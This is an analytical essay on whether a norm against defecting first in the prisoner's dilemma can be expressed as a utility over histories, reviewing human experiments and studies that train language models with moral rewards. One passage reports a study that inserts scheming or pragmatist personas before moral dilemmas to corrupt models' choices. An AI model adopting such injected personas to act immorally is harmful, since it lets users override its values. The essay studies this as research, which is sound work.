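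If the utility instead depends on the whole sequence of actions and observations, pressing the first button while the screen stays blank is a different history from pressing the second. Three histories follow from switching off and three from staying on, so a random utility favours each choice half the time. The same symmetry holds in general, so agents with random utilities over such histories have no common instrumental goals. If we know only that an agent has some utility over these histories, we have no reason to expect it to stay on, collect resources or do anything else in particular.

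The claim is therefore informative only if it restricts the utilities, for example by limiting which features of a history may count. People are unlikely to care whether Anna's moves match one sequence of coin tosses or another, and the processes that shape people are unlikely to depend on it. If histories that differ only in this way must have the same utility, Shah's construction no longer works. This restriction rests on a judgement about what people care about, as Ngo said it would have to, but the judgement seems safe.

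Simplicity also helps distinguish the norm from arbitrary behaviour. To describe an arbitrary strategy for ten rounds, we have to list a move for each of the 349,525 histories after which Anna might have to choose, and a utility built to match the strategy contains all of that information. For a hundred rounds, the list would have more entries than the Earth has atoms. Describing the norm takes only λ and a record of whether anyone has defected, however long the game lasts. But some pointless behaviour is also simple to describe, such as defecting in prime-numbered rounds or tossing a coin.

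The remaining requirement, which I think is the most useful, is that the utility predict behaviour in new games. A norm penalty helps us predict what Anna would do if the payoffs changed, whereas a utility that merely matches her moves in one game does not.

### Duties as goals

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument. Consequentialists believe the right act is the one with the best outcome. Others believe in duties that hold even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore suggested that we can restate theories of duty as rankings of outcomes, if an outcome includes the act and who did it. A penalty for defecting first restates a duty in this way.

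The ranking must specify whose acts count. Suppose Anna knows that Ben will defect first in the next round unless she defects now. Either way, exactly one person will have defected first. If she only wanted nobody to defect first, she would have no reason to prefer that Ben do it, and could defect now for the extra points. The duty requires her to hold back, so her ranking must count her own first defection against a history but not Ben's. Ben's ranking must do the reverse. Dreier and Portmore allow rankings to differ between people in this way.

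If such restatements always worked, consequentialism would be compatible with every moral theory and so have no content. Campbell Brown proved in 2011 that they don't. He split consequentialism into three conditions: everyone must have the same ranking, at least one act must always be permissible, and the verdicts in different situations must be consistent enough to come from a single ranking. For each condition, he described moral theories that violate it.

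The duty not to defect first violates the first condition, since Anna and Ben need different rankings. It satisfies the second, because a player can always obey it by cooperating. A stricter code might also forbid players to let themselves be exploited. If no one has defected before the last round and Ben is certain to defect in it, both of Anna's moves would then be wrong. No ranking can make both moves wrong, since one is always at least as good as the other.

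Shah's construction can fit any behaviour because it only has to match what an agent does. A moral theory also has to say which of the other acts would have been permissible, in many different situations, and it is much harder to fit a single ranking to all of that.

### A test

A norm utility is informative if we can write it down before we see the choices it is supposed to explain, and if some of those choices could prove it wrong. A utility of Shah's kind meets neither condition, because we need a full description of Anna's behaviour to construct it, and we could have constructed another one if she had behaved differently.

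To test "do not defect first", we can watch Anna in a round that she knows is the last, when she expects Ben to cooperate and has no future retaliation to fear. With the usual payoffs, she gains 2 points by defecting. We can increase this gain to 6 by raising her payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 9. We can also vary what happened in earlier rounds. The table gives the predicted move for several preferences, with a penalty of 4 for breaking each norm.

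| Situation in the last round | Selfish | Do not defect first | Do not defect if Ben cooperated last round | Never defect | Utility built to match her moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean history, gain of 2 | D | C | C | C | Either |
| Clean history, gain of 6 | D | D | D | D | Either |
| Ben defected only in round one, gain of 2 | D | D | C | C | Either |
| Ben defected only in the previous round, gain of 2 | D | D | D | C | Either |

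No two of the first four preferences give the same predictions, so four choices are enough to tell them apart.

We can infer a range for Anna's penalty λ from her choices. If she cooperates in a clean last round when defecting would gain her 2, but defects when it would gain her 6, λ lies between 2 and 6. She should then also cooperate when the gain is 1 and defect when it is 7. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's rule-following task works on the same principle.

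Some choices would count against the norm whatever the value of λ. If no one has defected before the last round, Anna might cooperate when defecting would gain her 6 but defect when it would gain her 2, with the same expectations about Ben. Or she might cooperate in the last round after someone has defected, when the norm no longer gives her a reason to.

A defender of the norm could explain that last choice by adding a second preference, such as kindness towards Ben. That is fair if the defender gives kindness its own weight and tests whether it predicts further choices. A defender who adds another preference after every failed prediction is carrying out Shah's construction one preference at a time.

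## Do people's choices show such preferences, and do moves alone carry what people care about?

When two players move at the same time, an observer who sees Anna cooperate in the last round can't tell whether she did so because she expected Ben to cooperate or would have done so anyway. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, Anna sees Ben's move before she makes hers, so experimenters can measure how many people will give up money to answer cooperation with cooperation.

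### Replying to a move already made

Suppose Ben moves first, Anna sees his move and replies, and the game ends. A selfish Anna defects whatever he does, because there are no later rounds. If she subtracts 4 from her payoff for being the first to defect, she does better by cooperating after he cooperates (3 rather than 1) and by defecting after he defects (1 rather than 0).

In *Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2017), 96 students in Zurich played this game once. Each player got 30 points for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 50 and the cooperator 5. Answering cooperation with cooperation therefore cost 20 points, or 6 Swiss francs. Before a die decided who would move first, every student chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move. The students also estimated how likely others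 were to cooperate after each first move, and earned more for accurate estimates.

Of the 96 students, 45 defected whatever the first mover did, as selfish players would. Another 36 cooperated only if the first mover had, 9 always cooperated, and 6 did the opposite of the first mover. Of the 36 conditional cooperators, 33 also cooperated when choosing a first move. So about a third of the students chose exactly as a player would if following a norm against defecting first were worth more than 20 points to her and she thought others were at least as likely to cooperate after cooperation as after defection.

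The conditional cooperators can't be selfish people or altruists who always give the other player's points the same weight *w*. With Anna's payoffs, such an altruist cooperates after the other player cooperates only if 3 + 3*w* is at least 5, so *w* must be at least 2/3. She defects after the other player defects only if 1 + *w* is at least 5*w*, so *w* must be at most 1/4, and no weight meets both conditions.

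But these students may just have disliked unequal results, so their replies don't show that they cared who started. If Anna loses 0.4 for every point by which she finishes ahead or behind, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to her, no more than cooperating. After Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 − 2 = −2 by cooperating. She therefore replies like a norm-holder, though she cares only about the final payoffs. No experiment with this game alone could separate the two motives, because its four histories end in four different pairs of payoffs. An experimenter would need two histories with equal payoffs and different beginnings, such as the two that end 5 to 5 with a different player defecting first.

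### Six utility functions compared

Miettinen and colleagues compared six utility functions by the share of students whose choices each could explain, given the students' stated beliefs. The table lists these shares, followed by a score that corrects for how permissive each function is.

| Utility function | What the player values besides her own points | Students explained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
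| Self-interest | Nothing | 28% | 0.16 |
| Altruism | The other's points, at a fixed weight | 44% | 0.02 |
| Inequity aversion | A small gap between the two payoffs | 60% | 0.28 |
| Conditional welfare | The other's points, with more weight when she is ahead | 82% | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | The same, with less weight if the other defected first | 83% | 0.26 |
| Homo moralis | The points she would get if the other used her strategy | 83% | 0.33 |

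The percentages tend to overstate how well the functions explain people's choices, because the researchers fitted separate parameters to each of the eight possible combinations of choices. For the scores, they used only four groups, one for each way of replying, and subtracted the share of possible results that each function would have allowed. A function that allows every possible result therefore scores 0, even though it explains everyone.

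The ranking depends on the method. Homo moralis has the best score, but a conventional statistical comparison with the same four groups favours conditional welfare and reciprocity. Those two differ only in whether the first mover's defection counts against him, so comparing them is the most informative test of a norm about who defected first. Adding that feature raised the number of students explained from 79 to 80. The experiment is good evidence against pure self-interest, but it provides almost no evidence on whether people care about final payoffs or about how they came about.

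### Cooperation with a machine

Self-interest can also produce cooperation in repeated games. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) measured how much people cooperate when they have no human partner to be kind or loyal to. They had 100 students in California play 24 repeated games against a computer and told them it played grim trigger. Against this strategy, a selfish player should cooperate throughout if the probability of another round is above 1/2, the same threshold as in Anna's game, and defect throughout if it is below.

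The students responded strongly to this probability. In the first round, 9.5 per cent cooperated when the chance of another round was 10 per cent, and 76 per cent did when it was 70 per cent. People can therefore learn to cooperate by calculating future points, so a rise in cooperation with the length of the game is no reason to infer a norm. Only two students cooperated in every round of every game. Someone with a very strong norm against defecting first would do the same if she applied it even to a computer.

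The students also made many mistakes. They cooperated in 48 per cent of first rounds, when the best policy was to cooperate in 33 per cent. More than half cooperated at least once after having already defected, which is pointless against grim trigger. Others began by cooperating and then defected, perhaps because they were trying to guess the last round. So some cooperation between people that looks generous may be miscalculation. Miscalculation seems unlikely to explain most of the conditional cooperation in Zurich, where the students had no future rounds to consider and simply chose between 30 points and 50.

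### Are the cooperators kinder people?

Another way to look for social motives is to test whether people who cooperate are also generous elsewhere. In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) had 278 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Each player then divided $6 with a stranger who would take part later, and about 45 per cent gave something.

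In one version of the repeated game, the gains from cooperation were so low that always defecting was the only equilibrium for selfish players. People who gave money to the stranger cooperated more in that version, by an estimated 16 percentage points. Giving had no significant relation to how often people cooperated in the three versions where selfish players could sustain cooperation. Most participants also said that earning points in the long run was a stronger reason to cooperate than helping the other player, doing the right thing or not upsetting anyone. Dreber and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly for the long-run payoff.

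This is decent evidence against altruism as the main cause, but weaker evidence against norms. A person may think it wrong to defect on a cooperative partner and still feel no duty to give money to a stranger who has done nothing for her. The participants' own explanations are more direct evidence about norms, although people are not always good judges of their motives. Even where selfish players had no cooperative equilibrium, 54 per cent of opening moves in the later games were cooperative. Self-interest explains this only if many people misjudged the game.

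A sharper test is to tell players when they have reached the last round. Dreber and colleagues cite two studies that did this, Cabral and co-authors (2010) and Reuben and Suetens (2012). Both concluded that most subjects were selfish. Together, the experiments suggest that self-interest explains most cooperation in long games, but that a substantial minority of players will give up money when they have nothing to gain later.

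### A slip and a deliberate defection

So far, a history has contained only moves. Suppose Anna and Ben play two rounds, and in the first she cooperates while he defects. He might have defected on purpose, or he might have pressed the wrong key and Anna knows it. The recorded moves are the same in both cases, so a utility function over moves must assign both the same value.

Many people would judge a deliberate defection differently from an accidental one. Suppose Anna thinks it is wrong to defect unless someone has already defected on purpose, and she subtracts 4 from her payoff for a wrongful defection. Ben defected in the first round, and she expects him to cooperate in the second and last. If he defected on purpose, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so she defects. If his defection was a slip, defecting is worth only 5 − 4 = 1 to her, so she cooperates. With her move listed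 first in each round, she prefers (C,D), (D,C) to (C,D), (C,C) in the first case and the reverse in the second. No single number for each record of moves can represent both preferences.

*It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2013) tested whether people take account of such slips. The computer again reversed one move in eight, but some players could see both the other player's choice and the actual move. When the two differed, 82 per cent of replies matched the choice. Some players took account of both: about 15 per cent used a strategy that treated an accidental defection like a deliberate one when the gains from cooperation were low, and about 19 per cent used one that overlooked an attempted defection that accidentally became cooperation when the gains were high.

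This doesn't prove that the players cared about intentions for their own sake. Anna learns nothing from a slip about what Ben plans to do next, so even a selfish Anna should overlook it to keep him cooperating. Games played once give better evidence, because she can't gain future cooperation by replying kindly. Rand and colleagues report that in a 2009 experiment by Cushman and others, 47 per cent of subjects responded to both the intention and the outcome, 37 per cent to the outcome alone, and none to the intention alone. A utility over moves could describe the 37 per cent but not the 47 per cent.

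### Utilities that depend on beliefs

The economist Matthew Rabin argued in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) that some preferences depend on what players believe about each other, which their actions don't reveal. His example is a couple who each choose between opera and boxing. If both go to the opera, he gets 2 and she gets 1. If both go to the boxing, he gets 1 and she gets 2. If they go to different events, both get 0.

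Suppose he expects her to go to the boxing. If he thinks she expects him there too, he sees her as doing what is best for both of them and is happy to join her. If he thinks she expects him at the opera, he sees her as giving up her own evening to spoil his. He may then be angry enough to go to the opera and accept 0 so that she gets 0 too. Her action is the same in both cases, but he strictly prefers boxing in one and opera in the other. Rabin points out that no payoffs attached to the actions alone could produce both preferences.

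Rabin measures the kindness of Ben's choice by comparing what it gives Anna with an equitable payoff, roughly halfway between the best and worst he could have given her. The difference is then divided by the range of payoffs he could have given her, according to lecture notes from Columbia University. If Ben expects Anna to cooperate, he can give her 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so cooperating has a kindness of (3 − 1.5)/3 = 0.5 and defecting has one of −0.5. If he expects her to defect, he can give her 5 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and the kindness values are the same.

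Anna's utility is her material payoff plus Ben's kindness multiplied by (one plus her own kindness). Suppose each point is worth *X* to her. If Ben cooperates, she gets 3*X* + 0.75 by cooperating and 5*X* + 0.25 by defecting, so she cooperates when *X* is at most 1/4. If he defects, she gets −0.75 by cooperating and *X* − 0.25 by defecting, so she defects. In a single round, Rabin's formula therefore amounts to a bonus of 0.5 for matching Ben's move. This resembles a tit-for-tat norm, except that Anna matches the move she expects now instead of the one she saw last time. Beliefs about beliefs don't matter here, because cooperating is equally kind whatever Ben expects of her.

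They come back when the players move in turn. In Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger's 2004 model, the weight a player gives to the other's payoff changes during play, according to *A Characterization of Intrinsic Reciprocity* (Segal and Sobel, 2008). Ben's kindness to Anna in this model is the number of points he means to give her, minus the midpoint between the most and the least he could have given her.

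Suppose Ben moves first and cooperates. His cooperation is kinder if he expects Anna to exploit it than if he expects her to return it. If he expects her to copy his move, he means to give her 3 when he could have given her 1, and his kindness is 3 − 2 = 1. If he expects her to defect whatever he does, he means to give her 5 when he could have given her 1, and his kindness is 5 − 3 = 2.

Suppose the weight Anna gives to Ben's points is half his kindness, and she cooperates after he cooperates only if that weight is at least 2/3. If she thinks he expected her to defect, the weight is 1 and she cooperates, but if she thinks he expected her to cooperate, the weight is 1/2 and she defects. Her reply to the same move therefore depends on what she thinks he expected, and either definite expectation would be wrong because she would do the opposite. The norm against defecting first avoids this problem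 because it depends only on what Ben did.

### Utilities that depend on strategies

Segal and Sobel instead let Anna rank her own strategies, given how she expects the game to go. Her utility is her expected material payoff plus *a* times Ben's, where the weight *a* depends on the expected strategies of both players. This weight can be positive when she thinks he is treating her well and negative when she thinks he isn't. They show under what conditions *a* rises exactly when Ben's strategy becomes nicer, but leave open what Anna counts as nice.

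This also captures what a player would have done if the other had moved differently, which the moves alone leave out. Suppose Anna and Ben cooperate for ten rounds. Ben may have been playing tit-for-tat, ready to defect right after Anna did, or he may have intended to cooperate whatever she did. The histories are identical, but Anna may think Ben much nicer in the second case and give his points more weight. Homo moralis preferences also depend on strategies, because they take into account how well a player would do if the other copied her whole plan, including replies she never had to make.

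The drawback is that choices reveal less about the utility. In one round, if Anna cooperates with a Ben she expects to cooperate, we learn only that *a* is at least 2/3. Segal and Sobel also leave aside games in which players revise their views as they go, since these would seem to require a ranking of niceness after every history. That makes their approach awkward for a norm about how Anna should respond to what Ben has just done.

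### Could we add beliefs to the history?

A defender of utilities over histories can reply that the record was incomplete and should include what each player meant to do as well as what happened. A slip and a deliberate defection then become different histories and can have different utilities. Each round now has 16 possible records instead of 4, so a ten-round game has about 1.1 trillion histories instead of about a million. But the norm hardly becomes more complicated. Anna still needs only one bit, which now records whether anyone has *meant* to defect before this round.

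The reply works formally, but someone has to know how to set the bit. In the laboratory, the computer records which key Ben pressed. When Rand and colleagues hid this information, cooperation fell from 60 to 32 per cent where the gains from cooperation were low, and from 75 to 59 per cent where they were high.

Asking Ben what he meant is a poor substitute. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players announce their intended moves in a similar game. Most messages were honest, but most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when those returns were low.

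Beliefs are harder to record than intended moves. Miettinen and colleagues paid students for accurate estimates of what others would do. They warn that this method distorts the answers of people who dislike risk, and that people may use their estimates to insure themselves against a bad result in the game. They did not ask what the students thought others expected of them, which a model like Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's also requires.

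Beliefs also fit awkwardly into expected utility theory, which requires Anna to rank every lottery over histories. Suppose one history includes her being certain that Ben would cooperate. She can't knowingly face a coin toss between that history and one in which he defects, because knowing about the toss would destroy her certainty. The axioms would therefore require her to have preferences about gambles she could never knowingly face. Intended moves don't cause this problem, because she can be unsure what Ben intended without changing what he intended.

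A longer record also makes it easier to explain away a failed prediction. If Anna defects on a clean history, a defender of the norm can say she thought Ben was about to defect on purpose. That explanation has content only if an experimenter asked her, before she moved, what she believed, and if she would have cooperated had she believed something else.

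## Can AI agents be trained to hold such a norm?

A developer can come close to choosing what an AI agent cares about by including a norm in its training reward. After training, she can show the agent any history and record its next move, which is close to making it replay a round with a different past. An experimenter can't do either with a student. However, the developer still can't tell from the reward what the agent has come to prefer.

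### Reciprocity written by hand

An older approach leaves the norm out of the reward. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) wanted agents that could cooperate in video games, where no action is labelled as defection and a betrayal may take many steps. Their program first learns two policies by playing against copies of itself. One maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and the other maximises only the player's own.

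The program starts a game with the cooperative policy. After each move by its partner, it estimates how much more the partner stands to gain from that move than from the cooperative one, and adds the difference to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the program switches to the selfish policy for *k* turns and then goes back to cooperating. The number *k* has to be large enough that the partner loses more than a chosen multiple of what he gained. With the usual payoffs, Ben gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator, and he loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection compared with mutual cooperation. If the multiple is 1.5, he has to lose more than 3 points, so the punishment lasts two rounds.

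Both rewards are plain sums of payoffs, so neither policy gives weight to anything about the past. All the reciprocity comes from the switching rule, which the designers wrote themselves because training might not have produced it. An agent that sees only the current screen can't answer yesterday's cooperation with cooperation today, so it needs some memory. Even with memory, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and agents that learn by playing each other may well settle there.

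The alternative is to reward the agent for keeping the norm. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* took this approach with pairs of learning agents in three iterated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Some of the moral rewards depended on consequences, and others on whether the agent followed a norm.

### A penalty for defecting on a cooperator

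Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi brought the idea to language models, which are programs trained to continue a text, in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025). They took Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google with about two billion adjustable numbers, and fine-tuned it, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task. Here the task was to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma and collect a reward for each move. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, a study that builds on theirs, writes the reward as

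*R* = *R*_env + α × *R*_action

where *R*_env is the model's material payoff, *R*_action is a moral judgement of its move, and α sets the weight of that judgement. For the norm that concerns us, the judgement is a penalty for defecting on an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. This is count (b) from earlier, and because the model sees the previous round's moves, the reward needs no extra memory bit. With a penalty of 4 and the usual payoffs, a model that defects on a cooperator gets 5 − 4 = 1 if he cooperates again and 1 − 4 = −3 if he doesn't.

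Tennant and her co-authors also tried the moral penalty without the payoffs, the payoffs without the penalty, and a utilitarian reward that counts both players' payoffs. Some opponents followed a fixed strategy, and others were learning too. The researchers found that models could learn strategies that suited their moral rewards, and that a model first trained to be selfish could unlearn this when the reward changed. They also found that some of the learned strategies carried over to other games with two players and two moves.

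These findings are about behaviour, which doesn't settle which norm a model has learned. A model that now cooperates may have learned "don't defect on someone who has just cooperated" or just "cooperate".

### What the reward teaches depends on the opponent

Suppose the game continues after each round with probability 0.9 and the penalty is 4. The table shows the policy a perfect learner would adopt under each reward against four kinds of opponent.

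| Opponent | Points only | Points minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates every time | Always defect | Always cooperate | Always cooperate |
| Defects every time | Always defect | Cooperate once, then defect | Cooperate once, then either |
| Tosses a coin each round | Always defect | Cooperate after C, defect after D | Cooperate after C, either after D |
| Plays tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Cooperate after C, either after D |

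The coin-tossing opponent is the best one to train against, because the reward then favors exactly tit-for-tat. Against this opponent, defecting earns 3 points on average and cooperating earns 1.5. If the opponent cooperated last time, the penalty lowers the average for defecting to −1, so the model should cooperate. If the opponent defected last time, there is no penalty, so the model should defect.

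Training against a tit-for-tat opponent has a different result, because the best policy is then to cooperate whatever the opponent did last. Suppose the opponent has just defected in retaliation while the model cooperated, so the opponent will cooperate next. The model may now defect without a penalty, which would get it 5 points in this round and 0 in the next, when it returns to cooperation and the opponent retaliates. Cooperating would get it 3 points in each round. With the second round discounted by 0.9, cooperating is worth 5.7 and defecting is worth 5. If both players have just defected, cooperating gets the model 0 and then 3, worth 2.7 after discounting, while defecting once more before cooperating gets it 1 and then 0.

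Even without any penalty, a selfish player facing tit-for-tat does best by cooperating. So a perfect learner can't learn the difference between self-interest, the norm and a flat ban on defecting by playing against tit-for-tat.

Training with the penalty but without the payoffs doesn't favour retaliation. After the opponent has defected, both moves earn 0, so the model's choice depends on how it behaved before the training. The penalty also does little to discourage constant defection. Against tit-for-tat, a model that always defects is penalised 4 points in each of the first two rounds and nothing after that, since the opponent no longer cooperates, so it loses only 8 points in a game of a hundred rounds.

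All of this assumes that the model takes later rounds into account. If training credits each move only with the reward from the same round, the model learns tit-for-tat from points minus the penalty, even against a tit-for-tat opponent. After the opponent has cooperated, cooperating gets 3 instead of 1 if the opponent cooperates again, and 0 instead of −3 if the opponent defects. After the opponent has defected, defecting gets 5 instead of 3 if the opponent now cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects again. But the model has to meet both kinds of situation to learn this, and a model that cooperates from the start never sees a tit-for-tat opponent defect.

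A high overall rate of cooperation is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a conditional norm. A better test measures how often the model cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round, when playing an opponent who sometimes defects unprovoked.

### Moral training under pressure

Singh asked whether the effects of such training survive when someone tells the model to play a different character. The study used three larger models, Google's Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 27, 9 and 8 billion parameters. It tested four versions of each: one with no further training, one trained on points alone, one trained on points plus the moral judgement of its moves, and one trained on points plus a score that another language model gave its moral reasoning. The opponent in training always played tit-for-tat.

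The test now used a set of short stories instead of the game, each with four possible actions. In one story, a poor family can't pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. Before the story, Singh could insert a persona, such as a pragmatist who thinks moral rules do more harm than good, or a scheming character from fiction.

Both kinds of moral training made the largest model's choices much harder to corrupt, while training on points alone barely helped. Results for the 9B model were similar but less certain, and those for Llama were too noisy to support a conclusion. Named fictional characters still led the morally trained Gemma models to choose worse actions. Moral training also lowered the 27B model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from a standard ethics test by about 11 percentage points.

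These gains are hard to credit to the norm. The 27B model already cooperated in more than 95 per cent of rounds before training, so there was almost nothing to penalise. In a follow-up that mixed personas into the training, the moral reward for moves applied in fewer than one in two hundred of the model's attempts. A perfect learner would also play the same way against tit-for-tat with or without the moral reward. Singh suggests that rare rewards may still push the training in a consistent direction, but concedes that a rare reward with no moral content might have had some of the same effect, which the study did not test.

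### How models play without moral training

A model may already cooperate before anyone penalises it for defecting, so we need to know how it plays at the outset. In early work, Akata and colleagues found language models that did not forgive another player for defecting even once.

Whether that breaks a norm depends on the norm. Suppose Ben defects in round one of ten and cooperates from then on, while the model cooperates in round one and defects in the other nine, earning 45 points. Under count (a) it keeps all 45, because it did not defect first. Under count (b) it may retaliate in round two, but each of the next eight defections is a violation, which leaves it with 45 − 32 = 13. It would have had 29 if it had retaliated once and then gone back to cooperating. A selfish player who had worked out that Ben would never retaliate would also defect nine times, so we can't infer a model's reasons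 from its unforgiving moves alone.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, using six sets of payoffs and fifty sessions. GPT-4o answered cooperation with cooperation 98 per cent of the time and defection with cooperation 2 per cent of the time. They compared these results with an earlier experiment on 112 people, in which the figures were 31 and 6 per cent.

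Those numbers are evidence that GPT-4o holds the norm, but its response to the stakes makes them less convincing. When a player who defected on a cooperator gained only 5 points, half of the people cooperated. When the gain was 45 points, only 15 per cent did. GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell only from 98 to 90 per cent between the same two versions of the game. It also changed little when the researchers described a point as worth 5,000 dollars rather than 50 cents. Either GPT-4o's norm penalty is enormous or it isn't weighing the norm against points at all.

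GPT-4o's replies to defection were less stable. When Lu and colleagues gave it the exact instructions that the human subjects had read, instead of a version adapted for machines, it kept cooperating even after the first mover had defected. The change of wording turned something like a conditional norm into something like unconditional cooperation, although the game was the same.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function to GPT-4o's choices, which gave a heavy weight, 0.61 per point, to a dislike of finishing ahead of the other player. As with the students in Zurich, a player who cares only about final payoffs but dislikes unequal results can reply in the same way as one who holds the norm. Lu and colleagues warn against reading the fitted weights as the model's real preferences, which seems wise given how easily its behaviour changed.

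Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, played quite differently in the same experiment. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes a similar split in a study by Piedrahata and colleagues, in which seven models played fifteen rounds of a public goods game. In this game, each player chooses how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. OpenAI's o1 series often defected, while models without the reasoning training mostly cooperated. *The AI in the Mirror* also cites work by Backmann and colleagues, who added moral stories to the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game and found that no model consistently behaved morally when its incentives favored doing otherwise. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may play differently, but the split suggests that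 a model's willingness to cooperate can depend on training unrelated to the norm.

### Training on an explicit utility

Lu and colleagues did not use rewards to change GPT-4o's behaviour. They wrote down a utility function, computed the best strategy for many games, and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and the answers. One version learned from the choices of a selfish player and the other from those of *homo moralis*, who asks what would happen if the other player acted as she does. The core of the moral utility is

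(1 − κ) × (her expected payoff, given what she believes about Ben) + κ × (her payoff if Ben used her own strategy)

where κ is the weight on the moral question.

Suppose Anna is equally likely to move first or second, and is sure that Ben will cooperate if he moves first and copy her if he moves second. If she does the same, she gets 3 in either role, and she would also get 3 if Ben used her strategy. If she instead cooperates when she moves first and defects when she moves second, she gets 3 or 5, an average of 4. But if Ben used this strategy too, she would get 0 when she moves first and 5 when she moves second, an average of 2.5. So she prefers to return his cooperation when 3 is at least 4(1 − κ) + 2.5κ, which means κ must be at least 2/3.

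This utility depends on whole strategies, so when Ben has cooperated and Anna is about to reply, it still includes what she would have received in the role she didn't get. A norm against defecting first does not depend on that payoff.

Lu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models followed their assigned utilities more closely than the original GPT-4o did in the tested games. The models' choices also shifted in other settings, including a market in which two sellers repeatedly set prices. When the prompt stressed competition, the selfish version charged the price that is best for each seller if the other charges it too. The moral version charged well below that.

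The low price is odd because the formula implies that a larger κ should push prices up when sellers care only about their own profit. A seller who considers what would happen if her rival charged the same price as she does should charge more, since two sellers with a common price earn most at the monopoly price. The model therefore can't simply have been maximising the formula in the new setting. It seems instead to have picked up a looser idea of decent behaviour that includes keeping prices low for customers, which many people would prefer.

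### Which other games are a fair test?

If an agent follows a norm in new games where doing so lowers its payoff, that is better evidence of a preference than good behaviour in the training game. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) distinguishes two temptations to defect. "Greed" is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and "fear" is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. The prisoner's dilemma has both.

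The game of chicken is a better test than the stag hunt of a norm against exploiting cooperators. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. The game has fear but no greed, because a hunter may be abandoned but nobody gains by abandoning a partner who stays. A model that answers cooperation with cooperation there gives up nothing, so a selfish model would do the same. In chicken, which has greed without fear, two drivers approach a crossing. Each would most like to go while the other stops, and the worst result is that both go. A model that declines to exploit a cautious driver therefore gives something up.

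Puelma Touzel mainly studies which norms would spread by themselves among agents who compare results and copy what works. The work is theoretical, with no trained agents, and its norms depend on an outside signal, such as a traffic light, rather than on past moves. Such a norm specifies what a driver should do at each signal and what to expect of the other driver. It can last only if obeying it is the best response to someone else who obeys it.

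For example, suppose each driver gets 3 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, she gets 4 and the other gets 1. The lights are never green for both. A driver who sees red is tempted to go, because the other may also have a red light. Obeying is still best for her if both lights are red at most a third of the time.

No signal can sustain cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A norm of cooperation needs something more to last there, such as memory of earlier rounds or a penalty that the players themselves feel. That gives a designer some reason to train the norm in rather than wait for it to evolve.

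Results on broader transfer are mixed. *Pedagogical Games* reports that moral rewards in numerical games with no moral language reduced a model's harmful actions in unrelated interactive tasks by up to 35 per cent. This happened only when the training game was an iterated public goods game about as complex as the model could handle. Two-player reciprocity games, which include the iterated prisoner's dilemma, did not produce the effect. Singh's morally trained models behaved differently outside the two-player game, but mainly in how well they resisted bad instructions, which is different from doing less harm unprompted.

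### A norm in the reward and a preference in the agent

Once training stops, the reward is no longer needed, and the model need not contain anything that corresponds to it. The table of opponents shows that rewards and policies don't match one to one, even when learning is perfect. Two different rewards led to the same policy against tit-for-tat, and points minus the penalty led to three different patterns of play, depending on the opponent.

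If a trained model cooperates, there are at least three possible explanations. It may expect retaliation and be protecting its future points. It may habitually give the cooperative answer. Or it may hold the norm, meaning that it keeps track of what the other player did and weighs breaking the norm against gaining points.

The last-round tests proposed for Anna also work on a model. If it cooperates only to avoid retaliation, it should defect in a round it knows is the last. If it has a habit of cooperating, it should cooperate in that round even if the opponent defected in the round before, when count (b) does not require cooperation. If it learned to weigh gains against a penalty of 4 points in its training reward, it should cooperate when defecting on a cooperator would gain it 3 points and defect when it would gain 5. A model that cooperates however large the gain from defecting may have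 learned an absolute ban instead, or may not be processing the payoffs, as GPT-4o appeared not to be.

The wording should change as well. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains a useful pair of prompts for a ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In one prompt the moves are called "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the other, the player may "cooperate fairly" or "exploit the other person for personal gain". The payoffs are identical, and both prompts tell the model to maximise its total points. If a model keeps the norm under the second wording and drops it under the first, it is responding to the moral language and not to who did what. (The instruction to maximise points is a complication. A model that defects in round ten may simply be obeying it.)

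A preference should also show up in choices that are not moves in the game. Suppose a tester lets the model choose which of two programs will play ten rounds against tit-for-tat in its place. The first cooperates throughout and gets 30 points. The second defects in the last round and gets 32. A model that subtracts 4 points for breaking the norm, and counts the program's moves as its own, values the second program at 28 and should choose the first. A model that has only a trained habit of answering "cooperate" has no reason to choose one over the other.

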